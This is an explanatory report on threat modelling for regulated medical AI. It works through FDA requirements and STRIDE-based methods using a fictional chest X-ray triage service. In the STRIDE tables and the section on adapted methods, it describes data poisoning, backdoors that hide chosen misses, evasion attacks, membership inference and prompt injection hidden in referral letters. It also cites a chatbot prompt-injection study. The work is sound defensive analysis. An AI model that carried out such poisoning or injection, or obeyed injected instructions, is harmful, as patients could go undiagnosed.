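# Threat modelling and vulnerability assessment for regulated health AI

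## Regulated health AI and what an attacker can target

Threat modelling means working out what in a product needs protecting, who might attack it and how, and what would counter each attack, ideally before any attack happens. The written result is a threat model. Vulnerability assessment means finding the weaknesses an attacker could use and judging how much each one matters. Medical device makers do both partly because regulators expect it, and regulators expect it because a security failure in a device can injure a patient. AI complicates this work because part of the product comes from data, so someone with access to the data may be able to change the product without touching its code.

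### When health software is a medical device

In the United States, whether health software is regulated as a medical device depends on what it is intended to do. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as, among other things, an article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the Act, judges that intent objectively. According to FDA's *Step 1*, the first page of an online guide for software makers, evidence of intent can come from a company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. In the European Union, standalone software with a medical purpose is a device in its own right, and its intended purpose also determines its risk class, according to *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024).

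In 2016, Congress narrowed the US definition of a medical device to exclude software for running a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, or merely storing or displaying data. It also excluded some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a clinician. This last exclusion matters most for AI, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of it. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explained the four conditions for this exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal. It must work with medical information, support a health professional's decision without dictating it, and let that professional independently check the basis of the advice. Software that reads X-rays fails the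 first condition, so it remains a device even if it meets the other three.

An AI-enabled device is a medical device in which at least one software function uses an AI model. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives this definition and distinguishes the whole device from the function that uses AI, and both from the model, a mathematical construct that produces a prediction from new input. The document is still a draft, and finishing it is among FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

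In US law, a cyber device is a device with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts unintended connections as well as intended ones, and a USB port that technicians use only for servicing is enough for a device to count as able to connect.

### The worked example

The following sections use a fictional cloud service for chest X-rays as an example. It flags images that suggest a collapsed lung (pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space between the lung and the chest wall) so that a radiologist reads those first. The service reads 2,000 images a day from 40 hospitals. About 2% of them, or 40 a day, are true cases. The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is 95%, so on an average day it flags 38 and misses 2. One scanner model supplies 10% of the images, or 200 a day, including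 about 4 true cases if the 2% rate also holds for its patients. The service retrains the model every year using images from the hospitals.

FDA has a Class II category, the middle of three risk classes, for software that prioritises time-sensitive images and reports nothing else from its analysis. One such product, qXR-PTX-PE, analyses adult chest X-rays for a collapsed lung or fluid around the lung, according to its FDA indications for use. FDA cleared another, CXRDetectAI, in July (FDA, 2026).

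The example's 95% sensitivity is also realistic. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists the triage product BriefCase with a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 X-rays. Specificity is the share of images without the condition that the product correctly left unflagged. But more than a fifth of those X-rays were positive, compared with 2% in the example. With BriefCase's specificity, the fictional service would raise about 180 false flags a day alongside its 38 correct ones, so only about one flag in six would be real. Staff used to that ratio may not find one more false flag suspicious.

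The manufacturer also plans a function in which a language model drafts report text. Its regulatory status would depend on the model's input. Faruq and Deoras give the example of software that summarises a radiologist's own findings and proposes a diagnosis from clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software. If the software also analyses the image, it is a device function and FDA will oversee it. The wider policy is unsettled. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and took comments until 19 October.

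### How the model is made, and how long it lives

A model of this kind starts as a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The manufacturer gives it training data, here X-rays labelled to show whether each patient had a collapsed lung, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's outputs closely match the labels. FDA's glossary of digital health terms distinguishes training data from tuning data, which developers use to choose among candidate models, and from test data, which must stay independent of both. Running the finished model on a new patient's image is called inference. It produces a score, and the service raises a flag if the score reaches a set threshold.

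Retraining repeats the process with newer data. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular use. The planned report writer would probably be made by fine-tuning a foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that another company had trained on very large datasets. Between retrainings, the X-ray model is what FDA calls "locked", meaning that the same image always gets the same score and use does not alter the weights. An attacker therefore cannot change this year's model just by sending it images, but could influence next year's, because some of those images will be training data.

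Granlund and colleagues divide the life of an AI medical device into seven stages, adapted from an international standard on AI life cycles. In the example, the stages would run as follows.

1. **Research and feasibility.** The manufacturer settles the intended purpose and finds out whether it can get good enough images.
2. **Design and development.** It gathers and labels the data, trains the model and builds the software around it.
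3. **Verification and validation.** It tests the model on separate data and checks that the product delivers its medical benefit where hospitals will use it.
4. **Deployment.** It installs exactly the intended version and chooses what to monitor at each site.
5. **Operation and monitoring.** It watches for drift, a change over time in the input data or in the model's performance, whatever the cause.
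6. **Continuous validation.** It reassesses clinical performance and decides whether the model needs work.
7. **Retirement.** It tells the hospitals, shuts the service down, and archives or destroys what is left.

The stages do not follow a strict order. Retraining sends the product back to the second stage while the old version is still analysing images, so several versions can exist at once, each at its own stage. Retirement can also take a long time, because rules on keeping health records may forbid the manufacturer from deleting everything, and stored images are still worth stealing after the product is no longer sold.

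### From threat to harm

In 2020 criminals attacked the university hospital in Düsseldorf with ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that the systems relying on them stop working. FDA cites the case, which helps distinguish five terms that people often confuse.

A *threat* is something an adversary could do, or an event that could occur, that would harm the product, its data or its patients. In the Düsseldorf case, the threat was extortion by a gang that could lock up a hospital's computers and demand money. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can use, here a flaw in the hospital's Citrix remote-access software. The *exploit* was the attackers' use of that flaw to get in. The *hazard*, the condition that put patients in danger, was delay, because ambulances had to take emergency patients elsewhere. *Harm* is injury to a patient, and it is uncertain whether the attack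 caused any. One woman died after her ambulance went on to another city, but prosecutors could not show that the delay had caused her death.

A software flaw causes harm only if every step between the flaw and the harm succeeds, so a list of flaws alone is a poor guide to danger. The danger depends partly on exploitability, which is how feasible it is for an attacker to use a vulnerability, given access, skill and cost. FDA's definition of a vulnerability also covers weaknesses in procedures, internal controls and human behaviour, such as a habit of sharing passwords.

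### Safety and security

Safety engineering deals mainly with accidental failures, such as the two collapsed lungs that the example system misses each day. Some will be faint, and some will be on poor images. The manufacturer can estimate how often these misses occur and weigh them against the benefit of the 38 cases the system catches.

Security deals with an adversary who, unlike a faulty detector plate, chooses where the failures fall and adapts. Suppose an attacker made the model miss every case from one common scanner model. Missed cases from that scanner would rise from one every five days to four a day. Across the whole service, they would rise from 2 a day to 5.8, and sensitivity would drop to 85.5%. A random sample of 100 images would probably not reveal the attack, since it would contain an average of only 0.2 true cases from that scanner. If the manufacturer then began checking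 results scanner by scanner, the attacker could use some other condition to trigger the misses.

FDA treats security risk management as a separate process from safety risk management, but asks manufacturers to connect the two because a control for one kind of risk can create the other. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords keeps intruders out, but may also lock out a radiologist who needs access overnight. Some risk, called residual risk, always remains after controls are in place, and FDA states that no device "is, or can be, completely secure".

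### What there is to attack

An asset is anything in or around the product that needs protecting. Security engineers usually consider each asset's confidentiality (only authorised people can see it), integrity (it is accurate and nobody has improperly changed it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). The table shows how losing each of these properties affects a patient.

| Asset | Loss of confidentiality | Loss of integrity | Loss of availability |
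|---|---|---|---|
| Patient images | Strangers see private health data, and nobody can take it back | An altered or swapped image produces the wrong result for a patient | The X-ray waits its ordinary turn |
| Labels | A diagnosis leaks, if someone can link it to a name | The next model learns wrong answers and misses cases | Retraining slips and accuracy may decay |
| Training pipeline | Little direct effect, but an attacker learns where to interfere | A fault reaches patients at all 40 hospitals in the next version | A faulty model stays in use longer |
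| Weights | An attacker can rehearse attacks in private and may recover facts about training patients | The model misses chosen cases while appearing to work | Flagging stops |
| Thresholds | Little direct effect, but an attacker learns how far a score must fall | Set too high, it hides true cases; too low, it buries them in false flags | The service cannot decide what to flag |
| Outputs | Outsiders learn of a patient's suspected condition | A flag disappears, or lands on the wrong patient | A warning arrives late or never |
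| Logs | Patient identifiers and results may leak | An intruder hides the traces and bad results continue | Nobody can tell which patients need a second look |
| Update channel | Copied updates expose code and weights | A malicious update reaches every hospital | A known flaw stays open |

A loss of availability seems less dangerous here than it would be for a ventilator, because the service only reorders a queue. When it stops, radiologists still read every image, and the 40 daily cases wait as long as they did before the hospital bought it. This holds only if staff notice the outage and have not come to depend on the flags.

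Loss of integrity is worse because the service keeps running and looks normal. Faruq and Deoras describe automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system's suggestions. One form is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. A radiologist who has learned to trust the service may leave an unflagged X-ray until later. A patient with a collapsed lung whose X-ray is wrongly cleared could then wait longer than if there were no triage at all.

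### Who might attack it

Among potential attackers, criminals have the clearest record of attacks. FDA cites two hospital attacks as background to its cybersecurity guidance, one in Düsseldorf and the worldwide WannaCry outbreak, and both involved ransomware. A criminal who wants a ransom or records to sell does not need to know that the service contains a model.

An insider, such as a manufacturer's employee or a contractor who labels images, does not have to break in, and a changed label or threshold can pass for ordinary work. A competitor would be more interested in the model's weights, which took years of data collection to produce. It would have little reason to hurt patients, but a stolen copy could reach someone who has one.

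Suppliers provide code libraries, cloud hosting and, for the planned report writer, probably the foundation model. Even a well-meaning supplier can be dangerous if it is careless or gets hacked. FDA points to URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two sets of flaws in widely used third-party components that raised safety concerns across many kinds of device.

Users already have permission to send images and see results. Some may probe the system on purpose, but more will share a login on a busy shift, and the FDA expects manufacturers to plan for readily predictable misuse. Security researchers look for flaws to get them fixed. Their findings help the manufacturer if it hears about them first, but if they are published before the flaw is fixed, anyone can use them, including attackers.

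One person can fill several of these roles. A criminal who buys a nurse's password has a user's access, and one who breaks into a supplier may be able to send the hospitals an update that looks genuine.

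## Threat modelling and what a learned model changes

Security engineers developed threat modelling for ordinary software, and medical device makers use much the same method. They usually learn it from MITRE and MDIC's *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), which FDA funded. MITRE is a non-profit US research organisation, and MDIC, the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, brings manufacturers and government together. The playbook lets manufacturers choose their own technique and organises the work around four questions from the security consultant Adam Shostack: what the team is building, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether it has done these things well enough. Teams usually go through the questions more than once, because answering one often exposes a gap in the answer to another.

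The method is easiest to follow on a product without AI, so suppose programmers wrote by hand all the rules the X-ray service uses to spot a collapsed lung.

### The four questions

**What are we working on?** The team starts by drawing the system, most often as a data-flow diagram. External entities are people and systems outside the manufacturer's control, such as a hospital's image archive and its radiologists. Processes are running code. One program receives the images, another applies the rules and a third returns the flags. Data stores hold the images, results and logs, and arrows show how data flows between these parts. The team then draws trust boundaries, which mark where data passes between parts trusted to different degrees. One boundary would enclose the manufacturer's cloud, and each hospital's network would have its own.

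A trust boundary represents an assumption, so two competent teams may draw it in different places. MITRE and MDIC recommend drawing the boundary as a closed shape, because a flow that runs around the end of an open line can be missed. A data-flow diagram shows little about the order of events, so teams often add a sequence diagram for steps such as logging in or installing an update.

Many teams use a checklist called STRIDE to identify what can go wrong. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it at Microsoft in 1999, according to *Threat Modelling for AI/ML-Based Healthcare Systems* (Jaal, 2024). Each letter stands for a type of threat that violates a property the system should have.

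- Spoofing is posing as someone or something else, which violates authenticity. An outside computer poses as a hospital's archive and sends in X-rays.
- Tampering is changing something without permission, which violates integrity. An intruder edits the results store so that a flag moves to the wrong patient.
- Repudiation is denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise. A hospital administrator switches off flagging overnight and later denies it.
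- Information disclosure violates confidentiality. An eavesdropper reads images from an unencrypted connection.
- Denial of service violates availability. A flood of bad requests keeps genuine X-rays out.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that the system's owner never granted, which violates authorisation. A user at one hospital exploits a flaw in the web portal to see patients from all 40.

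In a variant called STRIDE per element, the team works through the diagram one element at a time. All six threats apply to a process. Tampering, disclosure and denial of service apply to a data flow or a data store, and some teams add repudiation for stores. For an external entity, the team considers only spoofing and repudiation, because it may not know how an outside system works. At this stage the team also assumes that existing protections have failed. MITRE and MDIC warn against long arguments over categories. The portal flaw above, for example, is both disclosure and elevation of privilege, and recording it matters more than choosing between them.

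**What are we going to do about it?** The team can eliminate a threat, mitigate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. If the service does not need patients' home addresses, the manufacturer can stop collecting them, which eliminates the threat of someone stealing them from it. It can mitigate eavesdropping with encryption. Some risk will pass to the hospitals, which control their own networks and staff passwords. At this step, MITRE and MDIC worry most about risk being transferred without anyone saying so. If the manufacturer tells a hospital to install the product "on a secure network", for example, the hospital becomes responsible without being told which attacks it has to stop.

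**Did we do a good job?** The team checks that it has examined every flow across a trust boundary and recorded a response to every threat. It can also compare the threat model with what testers and outside researchers later find. The fact that a product has never been hacked is weak evidence, since attackers may not have tried.

### Does a learned model need a different method?

Two papers disagree about whether adding the trained model back to the service calls for a new approach. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, argue that traditional methods were made for systems with predictable outputs and fail on AI, which is probabilistic and depends on data. Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies*, a MITRE paper for the US government, describe many of the same differences but conclude that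 managing the risks does not require "an entirely new approach". The disagreement depends on five premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

A learned model's behaviour comes from data as well as code. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, point out that attackers can manipulate training data long before deployment, a route of attack that conventional software lacks. In the X-ray service, a contractor could do this by labelling true cases as normal.

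STRIDE has covered tampering since 1999, and poisoning can be treated as a form of it. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) diagrammed a health-monitoring system that trains its own model, including the steps for preparing data, training, tuning and monitoring. They then applied standard STRIDE to the machine-learning parts and found 18 threats, eight specific to AI and ten conventional. Poisoning fitted under spoofing and tampering, and evasion, the use of altered inputs to fool a model, fitted under tampering. Four outside experts agreed that the threats were relevant.

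STRIDE can cover poisoning, but Jaal and Bahsi identified it partly because they had drawn the training side in detail. Some earlier researchers had drawn the whole model as one external entity, which leaves only spoofing and repudiation to consider. Jaal and Bahsi also took their AI attacks from published lists, so they did not learn about poisoning from STRIDE. Their reviewers still thought that insider threats and backdoors deserved more attention. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and a team that had never heard of backdoors would be unlikely to think of one from the word "tampering".

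Classifying poisoning as tampering also does not determine how to defend against it. Mauri and Damiani analysed a solar-power system in which data-logging cards collect and sign the sensors' measurements so that the recipient can detect forgeries. The signatures do not stop someone from flipping the labels, because staff add the labels later. Likewise, in the X-ray service, a signature from the scanner can show that an image is unaltered, and a signature on the label can show who supplied it, but neither shows that the label is right.

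The second premise is that an attacker can exploit a model that contains no coding error. In an evasion attack, the software runs as its programmers intended and still gives an altered X-ray the wrong score, so reviewing the code would not reveal the weakness.

Defenders of the conventional method can answer that a thief with a stolen password does not need a coding error either, and STRIDE handles that case well. Jaal's thesis goes too far in maintaining that AI-specific attacks always need some conventional attack first, which would mean that ordinary security would stop them all. A hospital user who already has permission to submit X-rays can probe the model without breaking in, and Mauri and Damiani mention specially made glasses that let the wearer evade a face-recognition camera. Jaal and Bahsi's later paper says only that a conventional attack is a precondition in various situations.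 Ordinary security still reduces the number of people who could attack the model, which is a good reason to put it in place first.

The third premise concerns repair. With conventional software, an engineer can usually repeat a failure, step through the code and find the faulty line. Chase and colleagues say there is no good equivalent for AI, so developers may not learn why an error happened and cannot be fully confident that a fix will always work. If someone had poisoned the X-ray service's training data, the manufacturer would have to find the bad labels among years of images, retrain the model and validate it again.

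But some conventional weaknesses are hard to patch too. Chase and colleagues' own example is encryption that a future quantum computer could break, a design fault that no simple update will fix. And a manufacturer can often contain a weakness in a model without retraining it, for example by returning to an earlier, clean version or blocking suspicious inputs before they reach the model. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz greatly reduced attacks on a chatbot by cleaning and marking off the text it retrieved, without changing its weights. Retraining may still be the only way to remove the cause, but hospitals can get some protection before then.

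The fourth premise is that a model's outputs can reveal something about its training data. Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality by comparing two models. The first, *F*, is trained on a set *f* that includes one patient's record *e*. The second, *F′*, is trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with *e* replaced by a random record *r*. The training set is confidential if, for every record *e* in it, someone watching *F* run can learn no more about *e* than someone watching *F′* run. A nearest-neighbour classifier is the extreme failure. It labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar training case, so anyone who receives the model must also receive the training set.

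This threat also has a conventional precedent. A hospital that publishes a ward's average blood pressure before and after one patient leaves may have revealed that patient's reading, although nobody broke into the database. In STRIDE, this would be information disclosure, and Jaal and Bahsi did list membership inference (working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data). The threat is hard to spot because the information travels inside the weights, so a diagram of the running X-ray service has no arrow from the training archive to the hospitals. Encrypting the results does not prevent it, since the person drawing the inference may be entitled to receive them.

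The fifth premise is that attacks on a model succeed some of the time, rather than always or never. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried 50 hostile prompts on a test chatbot that read customer emails, and ran each prompt three times because the model's answers varied. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time before they added defences and 15% of the time afterwards. A 15% success rate would still be poor protection against a persistent attacker, because ten attempts, if independent, would have about an 80% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80). The study's figures are rough, since they come from one model in a sandbox and some of the published rates do not correspond to a whole number of successes in the 30 runs in their category.

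A learned model changes the answer to the fourth question, whether the team did a good job. A tester can often show that fixing a coding flaw has stopped the old attack completely. After strengthening a model, the tester can usually report only how often a particular set of attacks succeeded, and a real attacker may try others. Attacks that succeed only some of the time are not new, as password guessing and fraudulent emails show. Variable output also doesn't affect every kind of AI. The X-ray model is locked, so Chase and colleagues' concern about unrepeatable behaviour applies more to the planned report writer.

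The objections refute the claim that AI needs a replacement for threat modelling, but a team still has to adapt the existing method. It has to include the training side in its system diagrams, bring in knowledge of AI attacks from elsewhere and judge some defences by how often they work. AAMI, a US association that writes medical device standards, supplemented its existing guidance with CR515, a 2025 report. According to ANSI, the US national standards institute, the report addresses the threats unique to machine-learning devices. FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices likewise includes several AI-specific threats in its wider advice on cybersecurity.

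### What the adapted methods add

Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI method starts from assets. For each one, the team writes down what it is supposed to do, how it could fail and what would follow, a procedure borrowed from safety engineering. The team then matches each failure to a security property, which in turn identifies a STRIDE threat. Mauri and Damiani redefine these properties. For example, a model counts as available only if its outputs are useful and clearly distinguishable from random noise. An X-ray service that answered every request promptly with meaningless scores would not count as available under this definition, even though it would pass a conventional uptime check.

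The method's main advantage is drawing attention to assets that a team might otherwise forget. Developers use validation data to decide when to stop training, and Mauri and Damiani warn that a single altered item may stop it early. An attacker could also alter the cases that the manufacturer uses to check the finished model, so that a damaged model appears to work properly. Jaal and Bahsi object that the threats are not clearly linked to the diagram and that the safety procedure is hard for security staff who have never used it. Mauri and Damiani give a demonstration on a solar-power system, and Jaal and Bahsi give one on a conceptual health system. Neither paper compares methods on the same product, so they don't show which method would find more threats.

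Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's framework is also called STRIDE-AI but is a different method, so a manufacturer citing the name should say which one it used. Their framework is for generative AI, and it treats getting a language model to ignore its safety rules as elevation of privilege and making it waste computing power as denial of service. It would help with the report writer but would be less useful for the X-ray model, because it does not yet cover attacks that use images.

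With either version, the team still needs a list of attacks, and two public references supply one. MITRE's ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems. It draws on real incidents, exercises by security teams and academic research, and complements ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional systems. Its case studies can show how an attacker combined several steps, which STRIDE's six categories cannot. But Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz note that ATLAS contains no procedure for assessing a product. A catalogue of past attacks will also tend to miss attacks that nobody has tried or reported.

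The other reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 edition separates predictive AI, such as the X-ray model, from generative AI, such as the report writer. It classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Classifying by knowledge is especially useful because an attacker who has a copy of the weights can prepare an altered X-ray in private, whereas one who sees only flags has to learn by trial and error. An entry that reads only "tampering with images" would not distinguish the two. Jaal and Bahsi drew on the 2024 edition for their list of attacks. Like ATLAS, the taxonomy does not identify a particular product's trust boundaries.

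Attack trees show how separate weaknesses combine. The team writes an outcome it wants to prevent at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. For the X-ray service, the outcome might be that the model misses every collapsed lung in images from one scanner. An attacker could alter the images before they reach the model, get false labels into the training data or replace the weights. Replacing the weights requires both access to the place where the manufacturer stores the model and a way past the signature check. The team can then see that signing the weights blocks this route but leaves the other two open.

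MITRE and MDIC caution that attack trees take considerable expertise and that attackers may take a route the team did not think of. They also advise against assigning probabilities to the branches, which engineers do for mechanical faults, because there is no known effective way to calculate them for human attackers. Jaal and Bahsi see the main limitation as the lack of a way to draw the system or work through its threats systematically. A tree is therefore better for examining a dangerous outcome closely than for making the first list of threats.

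Systems-theoretic analysis covers more than the product itself. In its security version, STPA-Sec, analysts treat an accident as a failure of control. They map the people, software and equipment that direct one another, and ask what could lead any of them to act unsafely. Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* to study false data that reaches an uncompromised AI device through connected equipment. They judged 11 of 15 devices susceptible. One was a breast-cancer detector that receives images from a hospital archive, and another was an eye-disease detector whose camera came with a Windows 7 computer.

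The count of 11 reflects plausible routes of attack, not successful attacks. Mitra and colleagues matched products with published flaws in equipment that might connect to them, and for several products they had to guess the type of model. Their work has since led to a tool for identifying these false-data scenarios, which Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) present in *SAMD*.

Systems-theoretic analysis fills a gap in STRIDE per element. A hospital's image archive would be an external entity in the manufacturer's diagram, so the team would consider whether someone could impersonate it but might not consider what happens if an intruder controls the real one. A systems-theoretic analyst would start with the unsafe event, such as a collapsed lung that isn't flagged, and trace it back through the archive and the scanner as well as the model. However, an analysis that starts with physical injury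 can overlook a stolen model or leaked training data unless the team also counts these as losses to prevent.

The X-ray service could sensibly combine a data-flow diagram that includes training, a STRIDE pass using the ATLAS and NIST lists, and attack trees for the few worst outcomes. Systems-theoretic analysis would then cover the equipment in the hospitals. The table shows a sample of what the STRIDE pass might produce. Some entries could fit in more than one row, and the last AI-specific threat applies to the planned report writer.

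| STRIDE category | Conventional threat | AI-specific threat |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An intruder signs in with a radiologist's stolen password | An outside system poses as the labelling contractor's and delivers false labels for retraining |
| Tampering | Malicious software in a hospital attaches the wrong patient's name to an X-ray | Someone makes small changes to an X-ray so that the model scores a true case below the threshold |
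| Repudiation | A technician changes the flagging threshold and denies it, and no log proves otherwise | A contractor denies having changed a training label, and the pipeline kept only the final version |
| Information disclosure | A wrongly configured cloud store exposes patient images to the internet | A user works out from the model's scores that a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data |
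| Denial of service | Ransomware disables the server that returns flags | An attacker adds so many randomly labelled images to the training data that the next model's scores are useless |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone with an account for reading logs gains the power to install updates | Text hidden in a referral letter makes the report writer follow instructions that its author had no authority to give |

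## What regulators and standards require

No US statute requires a medical device manufacturer to write a threat model or to use a particular method. FDA asks for a threat model in guidance, where "should" means that something is recommended, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. Draft guidance carries less weight because FDA publishes it for comment and may change it. A discussion paper carries less weight still. According to the law firm Katten, FDA's recent paper on generative AI does not propose what the agency will expect.

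Manufacturers still follow most of the advice, since the agency that wrote it also decides whether they can sell the product.

### The binding US rules

Congress added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and the section took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to anyone who seeks permission to market a cyber device through any of FDA's main routes. The X-ray service would probably use the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The section also applies to an older product when a change to it requires a new submission.

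Section 524B gives manufacturers three main duties. They must submit a plan for finding and addressing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure, so that outside researchers can report flaws and users hear about them. They must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and supply updates. They must provide a software bill of materials (SBOM) listing the device's commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

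Manufacturers can fix known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle if these do not create uncontrolled risk, but they must justify the cycle's length. They must fix critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible if these could cause uncontrolled risks. Under the statute, failing to maintain secure processes or supply updates is a prohibited act.

None of these duties mentions AI. An SBOM for the X-ray service would list the library that runs the model, but the statute does not require a list of the datasets used to train the model.

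A second set of binding rules covers how manufacturers run their businesses. Since 2 February 2026, FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to document how they manage risk and to validate their software. FDA says manufacturers may also need cybersecurity processes to meet these requirements. FDA does not check compliance with the quality regulation when it decides a 510(k), but its inspectors can check later.

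To provide "reasonable assurance", a manufacturer needs some way to show that it looked for attacks and dealt with them, and a threat model helps it do so. FDA treats cybersecurity as part of safety and effectiveness, and gives the example of nursing station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. FDA might ask for more data. If the data were inadequate, it would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to the earlier product, and the manufacturer could not sell it by that route.

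### What FDA's final guidance adds

FDA issued its current premarket cybersecurity guidance on 3 February 2026. It has a wider scope than section 524B because it also applies to devices with no network connection. The amount of documentation should increase with the cybersecurity risk. A simple unconnected thermometer may need very little, but one that feeds a safety-critical control loop needs much more. Software whose failure could do serious harm may still need only modest security documentation if its design gives an attacker few openings.

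*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a dramatic increase in FDA's questions about AI security, and clients who were surprised to get such questions about products with a single USB port. The firm gives no figures, and it sells advice on the subject, but the questions fit FDA's broad reading of what counts as a cyber device.

FDA recommends that the threat model cover the whole medical device system, including hospital networks and update servers, and that the manufacturer work on it throughout design. The model should identify risks and mitigations so that the risk assessment can compare each risk before and after mitigation. It should also state the manufacturer's assumptions. Manufacturers can choose the method, but FDA asks them to explain their choice.

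In its guidance, FDA regards hospital networks as inherently hostile and recommends assuming that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets, the small units in which networks carry data. In the X-ray service, altering packets could change an image or erase a flag. Dropping them could keep an X-ray from reaching the model, and a radiologist might take the missing flag for a negative result. Replaying them could deliver an old result as if it were new.

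This assumption is too pessimistic for most hospitals on most days, but the manufacturer cannot inspect 40 networks every morning, and FDA wants controls that would hold in the least secure configuration it expects. A hospital firewall can therefore be an extra protection but not the main one. The assumption does not cover a contractor who sends false labels over a secure connection, so a team modelling threats to an AI product needs to assess its data suppliers as well as its networks.

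FDA also wants the threat model to capture risks that a traditional safety assessment might overlook. These risks can arise in the supply chain, manufacturing, deployment, connections with other devices, maintenance and decommissioning. At decommissioning, for example, a manufacturer might leave patient images in the cloud. FDA does not list data collection or model training separately. The manufacturer of the X-ray service could include purchased labels and pre-trained models under the supply chain, and the yearly retraining under maintenance.

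FDA recommends linking the threat model, risk assessment, SBOM and test records, which should let a reviewer trace each threat through them and quickly spot any threat with no matching test. Suppose the team records in the threat model that someone could replay an old result. The risk assessment refers to that entry and rates the threat with and without a control, such as a signed timestamp on every result. The test report describes a tester replaying a result and the receiving software rejecting it. The SBOM identifies the library that checks the signature, so if that library has a flaw, the manufacturer can tell which protection has failed.

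Manufacturers need to reassess known bugs that they have chosen not to fix. FDA points out that an error may be acceptable when it happens sporadically, but an attacker might learn to trigger it continuously. The same reasoning applies to a model's errors. If the X-ray model misreads images that contain an unusual marker, that might be tolerable while the marker is rare, but not if anyone could add one.

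FDA's examples of changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity include an algorithm change that leaves the architecture, software structure and connectivity unchanged. This example fits learned models badly. Retraining the X-ray model would usually qualify because it changes only the weights, but poisoned data does its damage by changing the weights. FDA hedges the passage, which only reduces what a manufacturer has to submit, and intends to consider known security concerns whatever the change. But a manufacturer who relied on this example alone could retrain every year without re-examining the security of the data. If a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covered the retraining, there might be no new submission to prompt that check.

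### The draft guidance on AI and its seven examples

FDA's January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices deals with the model more directly, but FDA had not issued a final version by early December 2026. MedTech Dive reported that finishing it was a second-tier goal for fiscal 2026, to be met if resources allowed. Taylor reported that it has moved to the top tier for fiscal 2027.

Two trade associations complained that the draft partly repeated existing guidance, according to *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* (McCarty, 2025). The draft's cybersecurity section does rely heavily on the general guidance, and refers to a 2023 edition that FDA has since replaced. The section adds a request to cover AI in the threat model and other security documents, some minimum tests and suggested controls, and seven examples of AI risks that cyber threats can affect.

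The seven are not all the same kind of thing. The table sorts them.

| FDA's example | What it is | Can it arise with no attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attack that adds false or altered training data | No, though honest labelling mistakes can do similar damage |
| Model inversion/stealing | Two attacks, one that reconstructs features of the training data and one that copies the model | No |
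| Model evasion | An attack that uses an altered input to get a wrong output | No, though a poor image can also fool the model |
| Data leakage | An outcome in which someone sees data they should not | Yes, if an employee leaves a cloud store open |
| Overfitting | A weakness in a model that has learned quirks of its training data | Yes, it is a common fault in training |
| Model bias | An outcome in which the model works worse for some groups of patients | Yes, if the training data misrepresents them |
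| Performance drift | An outcome in which the model's results get worse over time | Yes, if scanners or patients change |

In other parts of the draft, FDA explains how overfitting, bias and drift happen by accident. A model can be over-trained on features specific to one dataset. If patients from one group tend to come from one hospital, and more of them have the disease, the model may learn to recognise the group instead of the disease. Changes in patient populations or disease patterns can also reduce a model's accuracy after launch.

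FDA's seven examples overlap, so a manufacturer who copied them into a threat model would count some attacks twice. For example, FDA describes an attacker causing bias by manipulating training data, which is poisoning. It mentions backdoors only under bias, as a way to trigger biased behaviour later, but a backdoor could also make the X-ray model miss collapsed lungs in all patients. The examples omit prompt injection, the main concern with the planned report writer. The term "data leakage" is also ambiguous, because machine-learning engineers use it for test data getting into the training set, which makes a model look more accurate than it is.

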